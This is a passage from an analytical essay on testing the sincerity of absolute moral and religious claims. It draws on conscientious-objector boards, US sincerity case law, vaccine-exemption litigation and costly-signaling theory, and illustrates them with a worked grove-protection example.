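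Asking the claimant isn't a reliable substitute. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) argues that people preparing to negotiate predict their behaviour from their ideals, focus on what they want when they make decisions, and afterwards remember having acted more in line with their values than they did. In an earlier experiment by Tenbrunsel, negotiators misrepresented information more often when they could win $100 than when they could win $1. The usual explanation is that they weighed the benefits of lying. Rees and colleagues suggest that a larger prize may also make people stop noticing that a decision is a moral one, though the experiment didn't test this. If they are right, an objector could honestly promise never to give up the grove, sell it for a large sum, and later feel that he had kept to his principles.

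Removing the reward may also silence someone with a sacred value. A woman whose religious tradition discourages talking about holy places might speak up only because a veto would save a sacred grove. If the committee switched to majority voting and she expected to lose, she might say nothing. The definition therefore depends on whether she would still refuse to trade the grove away, rather than whether she would still speak about it.

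The requirement to refuse whatever the consequences is hardest on people who give way under duress. Suppose a man turns down every offer for the grove but signs it away when someone threatens his daughter. By the definition, his claim was conditional, yet few people would say he had put a price on the grove. The committee could allow for this by disregarding concessions made under threat. It would then judge Delsia Bare, the Kentucky landowner, by her refusal of more than $22 million and not by the contract she had signed partly because she feared a forced sale.

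But a person can face a terrible choice without anyone threatening them. A man who sells the family house to pay for his wife's medical care gives up one thing he holds sacred to protect another. People often judge such exchanges differently from a sale for profit. According to Scientific American's *A Taboo Exchange*, people are more willing to sell their organs for transplants if they hear that it is the only way to prevent deaths. A committee that tests an absolute claim by making people give something up to maintain it should therefore ask for money, time or convenience. If it makes people choose between the grove and someone's health, it may learn which of the two they value more, but not whether they would have sold the grove.

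## Questioning the claimant: interviews, boards and courts

A chair can question an objector, and the people who know him, to guess what he would do without the reward. Draft boards, employers and judges have examined claims of conscience this way for more than a century.

### A sequence of questions

Suppose an objector says that no benefit could justify felling the grove. The chair needs to know exactly what he is claiming before she can judge whether he believes it, so she might start by asking whether he would make an exception, for example if ambulances could reach the next village only by the new road. If he says yes, he has claimed more than he believes, but he may not have considered exceptions before, like many of Baron and Leshner's students. The chair can invite him to narrow his claim. A coached claimant gets past this question by always answering "never". A sincere objector who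 isn't used to arguing may do worse, because he feels heartless refusing the ambulances and hesitantly accepts the exception.

The chair can then vary how much harm the road would do and how likely the harm is. If she describes a route that would touch no tree, an objector who cares about the oaks should be interested, while one who dislikes traffic will look for another reason to refuse. But the people who opposed the road in *Lyng* needed silence as well as undisturbed land, and an objector who has the same need but can't explain it will seem evasive. Accepting a tiny risk also proves little about an objector's sincerity, since people in Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment often did so. A coached claimant can refuse every figure, though the chair may expose him by asking about risks he already tolerates, such as campfires under the trees.

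Asking an objector to choose between two things he holds sacred shows whether he has thought about what his value requires. For example, would he lose this grove to save three others from a reservoir? The Program on Negotiation's *Is the Issue Really Sacred?* describes the Lacandon Maya of Mexico, who believe that felling a tree removes a star from the sky but agreed to let the government harvest part of their forest. They said the deal kept as many stars in the sky as possible. The article treats this as a sign that the value only appeared sacred, but people who give up some stars to keep the rest haven't shown that they would sell one for money. A coached claimant can rehearse an answer to such dilemmas, while a sincere one may seem evasive because he insists that the choice would never arise.

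An insincere claimant can easily give any of these answers, but past conduct is harder to invent. The chair can ask whether the objector has felled old trees on his own land, or whether he supported the car park that replaced part of the same wood. A coached claimant can get around such questions by professing a belief that has never required anything of him before. A sincere claimant may have failed to live up to his belief, and American judges have accepted that "even the most sincere practitioner may stray from time to time".

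Finally, the chair can ask what he said about the grove before saying it could win him anything. A letter he wrote to a local magazine ten years ago is the best evidence she can get of what he would say without the reward. A friend who misremembers in his favor can defeat this question, as can an objector who saw the dispute coming and spoke up early. The question is also unfair to people who keep their beliefs private or whose beliefs are new. The US armed forces accept that a conversion, exposure to combat or a death in the family can turn a volunteer into a conscientious objector.

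The chair should ask about the claimant's past before explaining how the answers will count. In 1957, for example, the appeal judges in *Blalock v. United States* (OpenJurist) let a draft board consider that a man had changed his attitude to defence work after learning that his first answer had hurt his claim.

### Sincerity but not truth

American officials may ask whether someone holds a religious belief, but not whether the belief is true. The rule comes from *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a mail fraud case against people who claimed paranormal abilities. Justice Douglas wrote that the jury should not decide whether the defendants' doctrines were true. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to draft boards. A board could not reject a belief because it found the belief incomprehensible, but in every case it had to decide whether the man "truly held"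 it. The justices also warned that people express such beliefs in many different ways. So the grove committee could ask whether an objector believes that his ancestors' spirits live in the oaks, but it could not ask whether the spirits actually live there.

Dissenting in *Ballard*, Justice Jackson argued that it is hard to separate whether someone believes a doctrine from whether the doctrine is believable, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Ballard*. If he was right, examiners will tend to believe people whose religion resembles their own. A committee of churchgoers may readily believe a family whose grandparents are buried in the grove but doubt a newcomer who reports hearing the trees speak. Chapman (2017), in *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity*, proposes that courts judge sincerity by the ordinary rules of evidence but never infer insincerity merely because a belief is implausible.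 It would be sensible to give a committee the same instruction, though nobody could check whether its members privately followed it.

### Timing and contradictions

In January 1951 Philip Witmer, a Jehovah's Witness who worked in a hat factory, asked his draft board to exempt him both as a farmer and as a conscientious objector. He promised to "contribute a satisfactory amount for the war effort" from land that had produced only food for his family for 23 years. On the same form he wrote that the exemption for ministers did not apply to him. The board turned him down in February, and eight days later he asked it to classify him as a minister. He later told a hearing officer that a boy who makes snowballs is as responsible as the boy who throws them, which conflicted with his promise to contribute to the war effort.

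The officer recommended accepting Witmer as a conscientious objector, and the FBI's report included statements that he seemed "very religious and very sincere". But the Justice Department advised the appeal board to refuse him because of his inconsistent statements and his offer to help the war effort. The board followed this advice, Witmer refused to join the army, and a court convicted him.

In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), a Supreme Court majority upheld Witmer's conviction. It found no sign that he had been shifty or evasive in person, but held that his contradictory statements cast considerable doubt on his claim. "Even firemen become dubious after two false alarms," Justice Clark wrote. The majority also counted against him his failure to produce evidence that he had expressed his objection to war earlier. The justices had to decide only whether the board's decision had some basis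 in fact, not whether Witmer was sincere.

A man looking for any way out of the army would try one exemption after another, but so might a frightened pacifist who didn't know which argument his board would accept. The offer to help the war effort is stronger evidence of insincerity, because it conflicts with the belief he claims to hold. Even then, the chair should ask him to explain the contradiction before she draws a conclusion.

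Timing is weaker evidence when it is the only evidence. Someone who applies on the day his unit receives its orders may be afraid for himself, or may be imagining for the first time what it would be like to kill. The First Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court, called measuring sincerity "often an elusive business at best" in the case of an applicant named Lobis, whom officials had judged insincere mainly because of when he applied.

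### How often boards said yes

GAO's *Military Personnel* (2007), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes how the armed forces examine members who say they have become conscientious objectors. The applicant must show by clear and convincing evidence that he opposes all war on religious, ethical or moral grounds and that his beliefs are sincere and deeply held. A chaplain and a psychiatrist interview him. An investigating officer then holds an informal hearing and writes a report, the commanding officer adds a recommendation, and a senior official or board decides. The process took about seven months on average. Under a military regulation reproduced by Chan Robles, examiners are to give substantial weight to outward conduct and consider the applicant's upbringing, demeanour and religious activities.

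British tribunals had more ways to decide a case. In the First World War they could recognise "absolutists", who refused any task that would help the war, but they rarely exempted anyone unconditionally, according to Leeds University Library's *13 Questions asked by the tribunal*. Local councils often filled the tribunals with friends and relatives who had little experience of judging other people's beliefs, according to The Men Who Said No, a website sympathetic to the objectors. In the Second World War, tribunals sent many objectors to civilian work or non-combatant duties instead of refusing them outright.

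| Examiners | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US armed forces, 1988–90 | Up to 200 a year | 80–85% approved |
| US armed forces, 1991 (Gulf War) | 447 | About 61% approved |
| US armed forces, 2002–06 | 425 | 53% approved, 44% denied |
| British local tribunals, up to February 1940 | 8,335 | 13% exempted unconditionally, 69% on conditions, 18% refused |

The British figures come from a minister's answer in Hansard (1940), the record of parliamentary debates. By June 1948, the tribunals had given unconditional exemption to 3,809 of the 64,168 men who had provisionally registered since the war began, or about 6% (Hansard, 1948).

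Applications for conscientious objector status in the US armed forces more than doubled during the Gulf War, while the approval rate fell. Tactical claims prompted by danger could explain both changes, but danger also makes honest people think harder about killing, and officers may become stricter when they need soldiers. The approval rate also doesn't simply follow the fighting. According to the US Army's *Conscientious Objectors*, it fell from 74% in 2002 to 49% in 2004, then rose to 72% in 2006, while the Iraq war was still going on.

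We can't tell from these figures how accurate the examiners were, because nobody had an independent record of who was sincere. In 1940, a member of parliament asked why tribunals refused so many genuine objectors, and the minister replied, "I am not the judge of the tribunal." Neither man could have known how many of the 1,479 refusals were mistakes.

### Religious objections to Covid-19 vaccination

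When American employers began to require Covid-19 vaccination in 2021, personnel departments had to judge whether employees' religious objections were sincere, as draft boards had done with conscientious objectors. Under government guidance, they were generally to presume that an employee's religious belief was sincere, according to Constangy's *Religious Accommodations, Part Deux*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York rejected the claims of two executive assistants, Lori Gardner-Alfred and Jeanette Diaz, and later fired them. In the Second Circuit's *Gardner-Alfred v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2025), judges treated the two claims differently, though both were doubtful.

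Diaz said that her Catholic faith forbade vaccines derived from aborted fetal cells. Her pastor refused to sign a template letter saying so, and she signed and submitted it herself. She had attended a secular webinar about surviving Covid, subscribed to newsletters that opposed the vaccines on non-religious grounds, and taken other medicines without checking how they were made. The trial judge ruled against her without a jury. The appeal judges disagreed. They said that a person can have religious and secular reasons at once, and that a jury might see her persistence after the pastor's refusal as a sign of conviction. They added that Martin Luther was sincere even though the Catholic Church regarded him as a heretic.

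The trial judge had also understood Diaz to object only to vaccines that contain fetal cells or are produced with them, which would not have ruled out the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. The appeal judges thought her words could also cover vaccines tested on fetal cells. An examiner who doesn't first establish the scope of a claim can test a belief that the claimant doesn't hold.

Gardner-Alfred said she had belonged for twenty years to the Temple of the Healing Spirit, which opposes invasive Western medicine. She couldn't say what happened at its services beyond talk of "uplifting spirituality". She also couldn't name anyone she had met there or say whether she had attended more than five services in the past five years. She had undergone two surgeries and received dental implants. Her main document was a "vaccination exemption package", which she had bought for $487. The bank's investigator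 bought the same package for the same price, and it included a letter certifying that he too was "a member in excellent standing". The appeal judges held that no reasonable jury could believe her.

Both women had used somebody else's words. The judges gave little weight to the template and the medical history on their own, and ruled against Gardner-Alfred because she contradicted herself and had almost no evidence of her beliefs apart from refusing the vaccine. Relying on her vagueness is risky, because an inarticulate believer might be vague too. But twenty years of membership should have left some evidence that didn't depend on how well she spoke, such as an email with a link to a service.

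Other courts have disagreed about how much explanation to demand. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Courts Limit Employers’ Scrutiny of Religious Beliefs* counts six federal appeals courts that require fairly little of workers at the start of a lawsuit. ReligiousLiberty.TV's *Fourth Circuit Reinstates Religious Discrimination Claim Over COVID-19 Vaccine Mandate* (2026) describes a case in which the judges protected a worker's individually formed belief that her body was a temple, despite a warning in the dissent about limitless exemptions.

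But Religion Clause (2026), a legal blog, also reports several cases that claimants lost. In December 2025 a Chicago firefighter lost because he said that the "gene-altering aspect" of the vaccines violated his Christian beliefs but did not explain how. In February 2026 three school employees lost because they had not tied their "moral consciences" to any religious belief. An Oregon medical worker also lost after objecting to weekly nasal swabs, which she believed contained a carcinogen that would defile her body. HR Dive reports that the judges called her objection "personal and secular". In April 2026 their court declined to rehear the case, with eight judges dissenting.

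A claimant who knows the expected words has an advantage under these rulings. The firefighter might have got further if a lawyer had written him a paragraph linking the vaccine to a verse of scripture, whether or not he believed it.

Some authorities have avoided the question of sincerity. A Kansas law requires employers to grant religious exemptions from Covid-19 vaccination without asking whether the employee is sincere, and the state's supreme court upheld it by four votes to two in September 2025. In May 2026 a federal appeals court let a hospital system refuse exemptions because unvaccinated staff would have imposed an undue hardship on it. The Kansas law gives employees a veto that they can use whether or not they are sincere, though only for this one kind of claim. The hospital's approach makes a false claim less useful, but it also denies exemptions to sincere objectors.

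### Should officials ask at all?

Chapman defends sincerity hearings on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, arguing that an insincere claim is a fraud rather than a real request for religious accommodation. Wang (2023), in *Religion as Disobedience*, agrees that courts should take sincerity seriously but thinks they rarely do. Claimants passed the sincerity test in 270 (93%) of 291 federal appeals decisions under two religious freedom laws between 1994 and 2022. The Supreme Court had not found any claimant insincere in thirty years. Wang argues that such an easy test encourages "true believers and make-believers alike" to break the law, and that this damages the true believers' credibility.

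One of Wang's examples is John Ramirez, a Texas prisoner who asked that his pastor lay hands on him during his execution. In an earlier complaint, he had said that the pastor did not need to touch him. Eight justices thought there was ample evidence that he was sincere. Justice Thomas, dissenting, called the change a "bait and switch" after 18 years of attempts to avoid execution. A contradiction that helped convict Witmer probably would not have troubled the eight justices, but they did not have to defer to a draft board.

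Wang's 93% figure doesn't show that many false claims succeed. Most claimants may have been sincere, and people with weak claims may have settled or given up before an appeal. The government had also conceded sincerity in three of the Supreme Court's six full decisions. More worryingly, courts were almost 800% more likely to find claimants insincere if they had no lawyer. Lawyers may turn away false claims, but they also help clients avoid contradictions and find evidence. Bill Galvin, writing for people who advise conscientious objectors, warns that applicants without good advice could fail because a revised Pentagon form no longer asks them directly for evidence, though they still have to prove their sincerity. A hearing may therefore partly measure how well someone has prepared.

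Scholars also disagree more about what sincerity is than about how to test it, or at least they have written less about what it is. *Religious Sincerity and the Reasons for Religious Freedom* describes the standard as intuitive but "only thinly theorized". The grove committee will therefore find little guidance there on an objector who has talked himself into his belief.

### Errors and penalties in the grove example

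Suppose the committee appoints an examiner, human or machine, who correctly classifies 80% of sincere claimants and 80% of ordinary objectors. If the committee votes on 100 roads and every objector makes an absolute claim, the examiner's decisions would on average be:

| | Claim accepted | Claim refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objectors with a sacred value | 8 | 2 |
| 90 ordinary objectors | 18 | 72 |

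Only 8 of the 26 accepted claims, or 31%, are sincere, because ordinary objectors far outnumber sincere ones. One sincere claimant in five loses the grove. The examiner is still useful, because compared with honouring every claim, the committee builds 74 more roads and gains 2,600 units while overriding two sacred values. That is 1,300 units per value overridden, whereas always building would gain only 355.

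The committee could add a second examiner and require both to accept a claim. If their errors were independent, 64% of accepted claims would be sincere, but the committee would refuse 36% of sincere claimants instead of 20%. But the errors would often coincide, since a well-rehearsed story can fool both a chaplain and a psychiatrist.

A penalty for refused claims might keep ordinary objectors from claiming at all. An ordinary objector who claims has a one-in-five chance of avoiding a loss of 5 units, so claiming gains him 1 unit on average. He also has a four-in-five chance of paying the penalty *P*, so claiming stops being worthwhile when 0.8*P* exceeds 1, or when *P* is above 1.25 units. A sincere claimant has a one-in-five chance of paying it, so his average penalty is about 0.25 units. But the sincere claimants whom the examiner misjudges bear all of this, losing the grove and paying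 the full 1.25 units.

If the penalty works, only sincere objectors make claims, so every refusal is a mistake. The committee would then be tempted to accept everyone, but if it did, ordinary objectors would start claiming again. To deter them, it would have to keep refusing and fining people it had good reason to believe.

The necessary penalty also rises quickly under less favourable assumptions. If neighbours' admiration is worth 2 units to an ordinary objector even when the examiner refuses his claim, the penalty must exceed 3.75 units. If he would lose 20 units from the road instead of 5, it must exceed 5. Someone with a conditional claim is harder to deter because he expects the examiner to believe him. If he thinks he has an 80% chance of success, the penalty must exceed 20 units, even if he would give up the grove to avoid any certain loss above 5 units.

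A chair could instead penalise only provable misconduct, such as forging a letter. The trial judge in the Federal Reserve case ordered Gardner-Alfred, Diaz and their lawyer to pay about $54,000 for withholding documents, and the appeal judges upheld the order even though they let Diaz's claim continue. Penalising only provable misconduct spares honest people whom an examiner misjudges, but it does not deter an objector who simply says the grove is beyond price and leaves no documents to check.

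## Reading costly signals: sunk costs, tied hands and burned bridges

If an objector leaves no documents, a committee can still look at what he does. He might resign from the firm that will build the road, swear before his congregation that he will never accept it, or break with old friends who want it. Such acts are some evidence that he is sincere, because most people would not do them just to avoid traffic noise. But people also make sacrifices tactically, and some sacrifices make a person behave as if an insincere claim were sincere.

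### Giving up the freedom to yield

Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because an opponent has to give way to someone who plainly can't back down. On this view, giving up options can help in a dispute, though people usually think it an advantage to keep them open.

Schelling imagines a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller that he will go no higher is cheap talk. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can see that. The bet makes his originally false claim about his limit true, even though the house is still worth $20,000 to him.

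Absolute moral claims suit this tactic well. Schelling points out that people find a firm commitment to a principle easier to believe than one to an odd figure such as $2.07½ an hour. An objector who demands 200 units for the grove could presumably accept 190, but one who says "never" has given no figure to bargain down. Schelling also notes that the seller can undermine the house buyer's bet by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel it, whereas nobody can be paid to cancel a vow to God or a promise to a dead parent.

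The tactic becomes dangerous when both sides use it. One member may vow to keep all machinery out of the grove while another vows to accept only the surface road. Neither can then agree to a tunnel, even if both would have preferred it to deadlock.

### What makes a signal hard to fake

Schelling's buyer shows how conduct can bind someone. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out when conduct can also reveal what someone was already like. In his example, employers can observe schooling but not ability. Even schooling that teaches nothing useful can identify able workers, if less able ones find it too much trouble for the wage it would bring. In general, a signal must be worth the trouble for those who are genuine but not for those who would fake it.

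In the grove example, a veto that costs 6 units to use meets this condition, unless the neighbours' admiration makes up the difference. Sincere and ordinary objectors would both give up the same 6 units and differ only in what they get in return. In Spence's example, the cost itself differs because studying is harder for some people than for others. LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory that studies religion experimentally, describes a related difference in religious signals, which may bring committed people social benefits that others value less. A weekly dawn vigil among the oaks would be miserable for a man who only dislikes traffic, but a woman who reveres the trees might look forward to it. The vigil is good evidence of her sincerity even though she gives up very little. The chair should therefore ask how much an act would have cost someone who was pretending, not how much the claimant has suffered.

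### Four ways to pay

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two kinds of costly signal that governments send. A government sinks costs when it incurs them at the start and can't recover them whatever happens later. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss only if it later backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these definitions combine two separate questions, when the signaller incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on keeping its word. Separating them gives two more kinds of signal. These are installment costs, which the signaller incurs later in any case, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but can recover by following through.

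| Kind of cost | When the signaller pays | Effect of keeping one's word | A moral example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | An engineer resigns from the firm that will build the road |
| Installment | Later | None | A woman breaks with friends who want the road and goes without their company for years |
| Reducible | Now | Recovers the cost | A man who threatens to sue pays a lawyer to prepare the case |
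| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A man swears before his congregation that he will never accept the road |

Most real acts combine several of these. The engineer loses this month's salary at once, may earn less for years, and would look ridiculous if he later spoke in favour of the road. Considering each consequence separately helps a chair see which ones a bluffer would have minded.

Reducible costs are easy to overlook because they often look like ordinary preparation. Quek's example is a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo, and Soviet intelligence reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. Neither step made the United States more likely to win a war. But the hospital report was among the intelligence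 that reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he wrote to propose a settlement. A chair can look for similar preparations, such as whether an objector who threatens an appeal has cleared two years of his calendar for it.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost in an online experiment with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost attached to the threat, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly", and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

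| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

Figures are safer to compare along a row than down a column. All the threats in the first column cost nothing, yet their ratings differ by more than a point, so the wording alone must have affected the answers.

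For three of the four kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than none. Fearon had suspected this, because a half-hearted signal may suggest that the sender isn't resolved enough to send a bigger one. High sunk costs and tightly tied hands raised the ratings. High installment costs were not clearly better than no cost, perhaps because people discount what a sender will only pay later. Reducible costs raised the ratings at both levels, and Quek guesses that this is because people expect a sender to want the money back.

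That guess also explains why reducible costs can mislead a committee about sincerity. Once a man has paid his lawyer, suing is cheaper for him, so he may go ahead even if he was bluffing when he paid. The participants judged only whether the threat was believable, which is what a country facing an army needs to know. A committee that wants to protect sacred values also needs to know why the objector will not yield.

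### Pricing a public vow

Suppose the committee keeps the free veto, but the other four members challenge one absolute claim in five by announcing that they will build anyway. The objector can then back down or fight the decision through appeals and the courts. For simplicity, assume that fighting always saves the grove.

Suppose a tactical objector has publicly vowed never to accept the road but would back down if the others challenged him. Compared with keeping quiet, he gains 5 units in the four cases out of five in which nobody challenges him, or 4 units on average. In the remaining case the road goes ahead and he also loses *A* units of standing with his neighbours, an average loss of *A*/5. The vow leaves him worse off on average only if *A*/5 is more than 4, so he must lose more than 20 units of standing by backing down, four times the 5 units he loses from the road itself.

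Even a cost of 21 may not be enough, because the objector could fight. Suppose a fight would cost him 10 units. Before the vow he would never have fought, since he would be spending 10 to save 5. After the vow, fighting leaves him 5 units worse off and backing down leaves him 21 worse off, so he fights. The vow still earns him 3 units on average, so he makes it. The committee then sees him keep his vow under pressure, exactly as a sincere objector would. The others are right to believe that he will fight, but tying his hands has not made his claim sincere, because his loss from the road itself is still only 5 units.

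To deter him, fighting must also be costly. Over five claims he would save the grove five times, gaining 25 units in total, and fight once, so the fight must cost him more than 25 units.

| Share of claims that the others challenge | Backing down must cost more than | Fighting must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 in 10 | 45 | 50 |

Both conditions have to hold, and the last column is bad for sincere objectors, who fight whenever they are challenged. If one claim in five is challenged and they lose just over 25 units in a fight, they lose just over 5 on average. That is as much as they would lose through a sunk cost large enough to deter ordinary objectors. With tied hands, most sincere objectors lose nothing, but those who are challenged lose five times as much as they would through the sunk cost. Sincere objectors would do better only if they found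 fighting easier than pretenders do, as with the vigil.

A vow can also help the objector by discouraging challenges. If the other members see that he will now fight, they may stop testing him, and he keeps his 5 units without having to fight for them. Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs where they can, although it makes backing down harder and war more likely. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, in the sense that they always follow through. A leader may do so because the signal has made backing down worse for him than fighting.

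Objectors with conditional claims fare worst. When the penalty for backing down exceeds 20 units, a tactical objector who calculates correctly never incurs it, since he either makes no vow or fights. A conditional objector vows because she believes she will never give way. If the fight turns out harder than she imagined, she backs down and loses both the grove and her standing, though she was honest throughout.

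Backing down can also become more damaging as a dispute goes on, as it does in public confrontations in Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). If the same happens to an objector, a refusal in the first month is better evidence of what he values than one in the third year, when he may just be too embarrassed to stop. However, objectors may have little control over this damage. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, cite an experiment by Michael Tomz in which backing down hurt a leader more after fighting had begun, but shows of force before the fighting did not increase the damage.

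### Burned bridges

A person who burns a bridge cannot retreat at all, whereas one who ties his hands can still retreat and take a penalty. Mervin Raudabaugh, the Pennsylvania farmer who sold his development rights to a farmland trust, can no longer sell his fields for a data center, even if he comes to want the money. If another developer calls and he says no, his refusal isn't evidence of his preferences, because he couldn't have said yes. The evidence is what he gave up when he signed. A chair should therefore ask what choices an objector had when he burned the bridge, and give little weight to how firmly he has stood since.

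Breaking with former allies is also less informative when the objector loses little by it. Someone who leaves the business association that campaigned for the road may have been about to let his membership lapse anyway. Or he may lose ten friends there and gain twenty among the grove's defenders. The break is most informative when he has nobody else to turn to.

Leaders can burn a bridge by raising their own followers' expectations. Schelling describes union officials who persuade their members that the company can easily pay $2 an hour and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less. The officials can then truthfully tell the company that they would lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60. Similarly, the head of a residents' group might spend months calling any compromise a desecration, then tell the committee that his members would never forgive one. He would be right, but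 he would have created the constraint himself. The committee's chair could learn more by finding out what the residents thought before he began.

### Whether onlookers punish a retreat

A public vow ties the speaker's hands only if the audience disapproves of breaking it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), asked 2,226 Americans to judge a president's handling of a foreign invasion. 51% approved when the president had said the country would stay out and it did, but only 29% approved when the president had threatened to send troops and then did nothing. The country stayed out in both cases, so the 22-point difference measures the penalty for an empty threat.

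The researchers also tested the opposite reversal. Of participants who read that the president had promised to stay out and then sent troops, 41% approved, compared with 53% when the president had threatened to send troops and did. Breaking the promise lowered approval by 12 points. Levy and colleagues suspect that participants took "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". "I will never sell" is closer to this kind of promise than to a threat, but a person who has said "never, at any price" has ruled out that reading and so might not get the milder penalty.

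The penalty disappeared when the president had a good reason for changing course. When participants read that he had dropped the threat because of new information, and that military experts agreed, 65% approved, a larger share than when he stayed out from the start. Given a similar explanation, participants approved of a president who broke a promise to stay out about as much as one who threatened force and used it.

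A chair can help people out of vows they regret by following Schelling's advice to negotiators, which is to show an opponent how a moderate concession could fit the opponent's original principles. A new survey of the oaks or a redesigned route might let a conditional objector say truthfully that the facts have changed. But a tactical objector can say the same thing. If he knows when he makes his vow that the county will publish a new survey in the spring, he risks very little.

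In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025), Reiter argues that governments look for such exits too. He says states are so afraid of being dragged into the wrong war that they rarely tie their hands, and prefer to sink costs. Every alliance treaty since 1945, he says, contains language that lets members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. He limits the argument to commitments to go to war, where a mistake could be catastrophic. Someone who vows to save a grove has less to fear from being inflexible and may bind himself more readily. The wording of the vow still matters, because a man who swears never to accept "this road" can still accept another.

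### Whether the other side notices

Kennedy's televised speech about the blockade of Cuba is a standard example of a leader tying his hands in public. Yet historical evidence suggests that Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Other critics add that leaders consider unambiguous threats imprudent, and that citizens care more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches an earlier speech.

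Researchers who defend the theory have a partial answer. If audience costs work, opponents will often give way before a leader has to choose between fighting and humiliation, so history will contain few cases of leaders suffering those costs. That makes the theory hard to refute with case studies, which is one reason researchers have turned to experiments.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to consider a dispute between the United States and an invented country over a military base. In some versions, the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In others, the leader made no threat. The share of participants who expected the leader's own people to approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. Before learning what the leader did, participants who read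 about a threat were also more likely to expect an attack, by 22 points if the country was a democracy and 24 if it was a dictatorship.

The participants therefore understood that an empty threat would hurt the leader at home. The experiment doesn't establish that they believed the threat for that reason, because they may just have thought that a country that threatens force is more likely to use it. They also made no clear distinction between democracies and dictatorships, although many theorists expect voters to punish leaders more effectively than a dictator's subjects can.

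Politicians seem to read signals much as the public does. In a 2018 study, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon presented a hypothetical crisis to current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. According to Quek's review of the research, both sunk costs and tied hands made threats more credible, and the politicians' responses were similar to those of a national sample.

The results were less encouraging when people played for money. In Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), players assigned high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost when they made a threat. Paying was therefore an informative signal, but opponents were equally likely to give way whether or not a player paid. Even free threats deterred 51% of those who received them online and 56% in a laboratory.

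The cost in those games was small, 2 on a scale of 10, and low costs also failed to impress participants in Quek's later experiment. In theory, the 2016 signal was costly enough to separate resolved players from the rest, so the receivers ignored evidence they could have used. A committee could make the same mistake with a pensioner who gives up a week's income to print leaflets about the grove. The sum would look trivial to a lawyer on the committee, but few people in the pensioner's position would spend it just to avoid some noise, so the chair should compare a sacrifice with the claimant's means.

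### What one's own side really does

An objector who considers retreating or breaking with his allies has to guess how they will react. Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, found that people overestimate how badly their allies will react. In their first study, 500 American Democrats and Republicans considered switching to the other party's view on abortion, immigration or guns. Some predicted how strongly a fellow party member would reject them for switching, and others said how strongly they would reject a fellow member who switched. Predicted rejection averaged 3.95 on a seven-point scale, while reported rejection averaged 2.59.

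People might claim to be more tolerant than they are, so the second study had 278 participants chat for five minutes in pairs from the same party. The researchers then told one member of each pair that the other had become slightly less committed to the party's view. Of the participants who had supposedly changed their minds, 79% expected a worse reaction than their partner reported. About 19% expected their partner to choose someone else for a paid task the pair were due to do together, but only 8% of partners did.

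This affects the two kinds of signal differently. If a man breaks with his friends over the grove expecting them to shun him for years, the break is good evidence of his resolve even if they forgive him within a month, because he acted on the loss he expected. But a conditional objector who has come to favour a compromise may keep refusing it because she fears a punishment that her allies would never inflict, which makes her objection look more absolute than it is. In a pilot survey by Spelman and colleagues, people who expected harsher treatment for changing their minds were more likely to keep quiet about it.

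The chair could suggest that she sound out a few allies privately before deciding. In another of the studies, people made more accurate predictions after reflecting on their past loyalty to the group, so reminding her of what she has already done for the grove might also help. But most participants were strangers or near-strangers, and none had broken a vow. Neighbours who have campaigned together for three years may be less forgiving.

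Time to think may also make the signals more reliable. *Intuitive and deliberative processes underlying commitment signaling for cooperative assortment* (Lang, Ružičková and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which 2,223 participants could pay to signal commitment in a game where players contribute to a common pool. When players had to decide quickly, only expensive signals separated cooperative players from selfish ones, and even those did not consistently predict who would cooperate. When players had to wait before deciding, cooperative players chose the cheap signal more often than selfish players did and contributed more to the pool.

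A dramatic gesture in the heat of a public hearing may be weaker evidence of sincerity than a modest one that the objector has had two weeks to consider. The game rewarded cooperation and did not involve sacred values, but the result is a reason not to judge sincerity by the size of a sacrifice alone.

The sacrifice must also be voluntary. In four earlier studies with 1,440 participants, Lang and colleagues (2023) found that players who chose to send a costly signal were more cooperative, but that the same signal did not distinguish cooperative players from others when the researchers assigned people to send it. The chair learns little from seeing an objector keep vigil in the grove if every member of the congregation has to be there. She learns more if he could have stayed at home without anyone minding.

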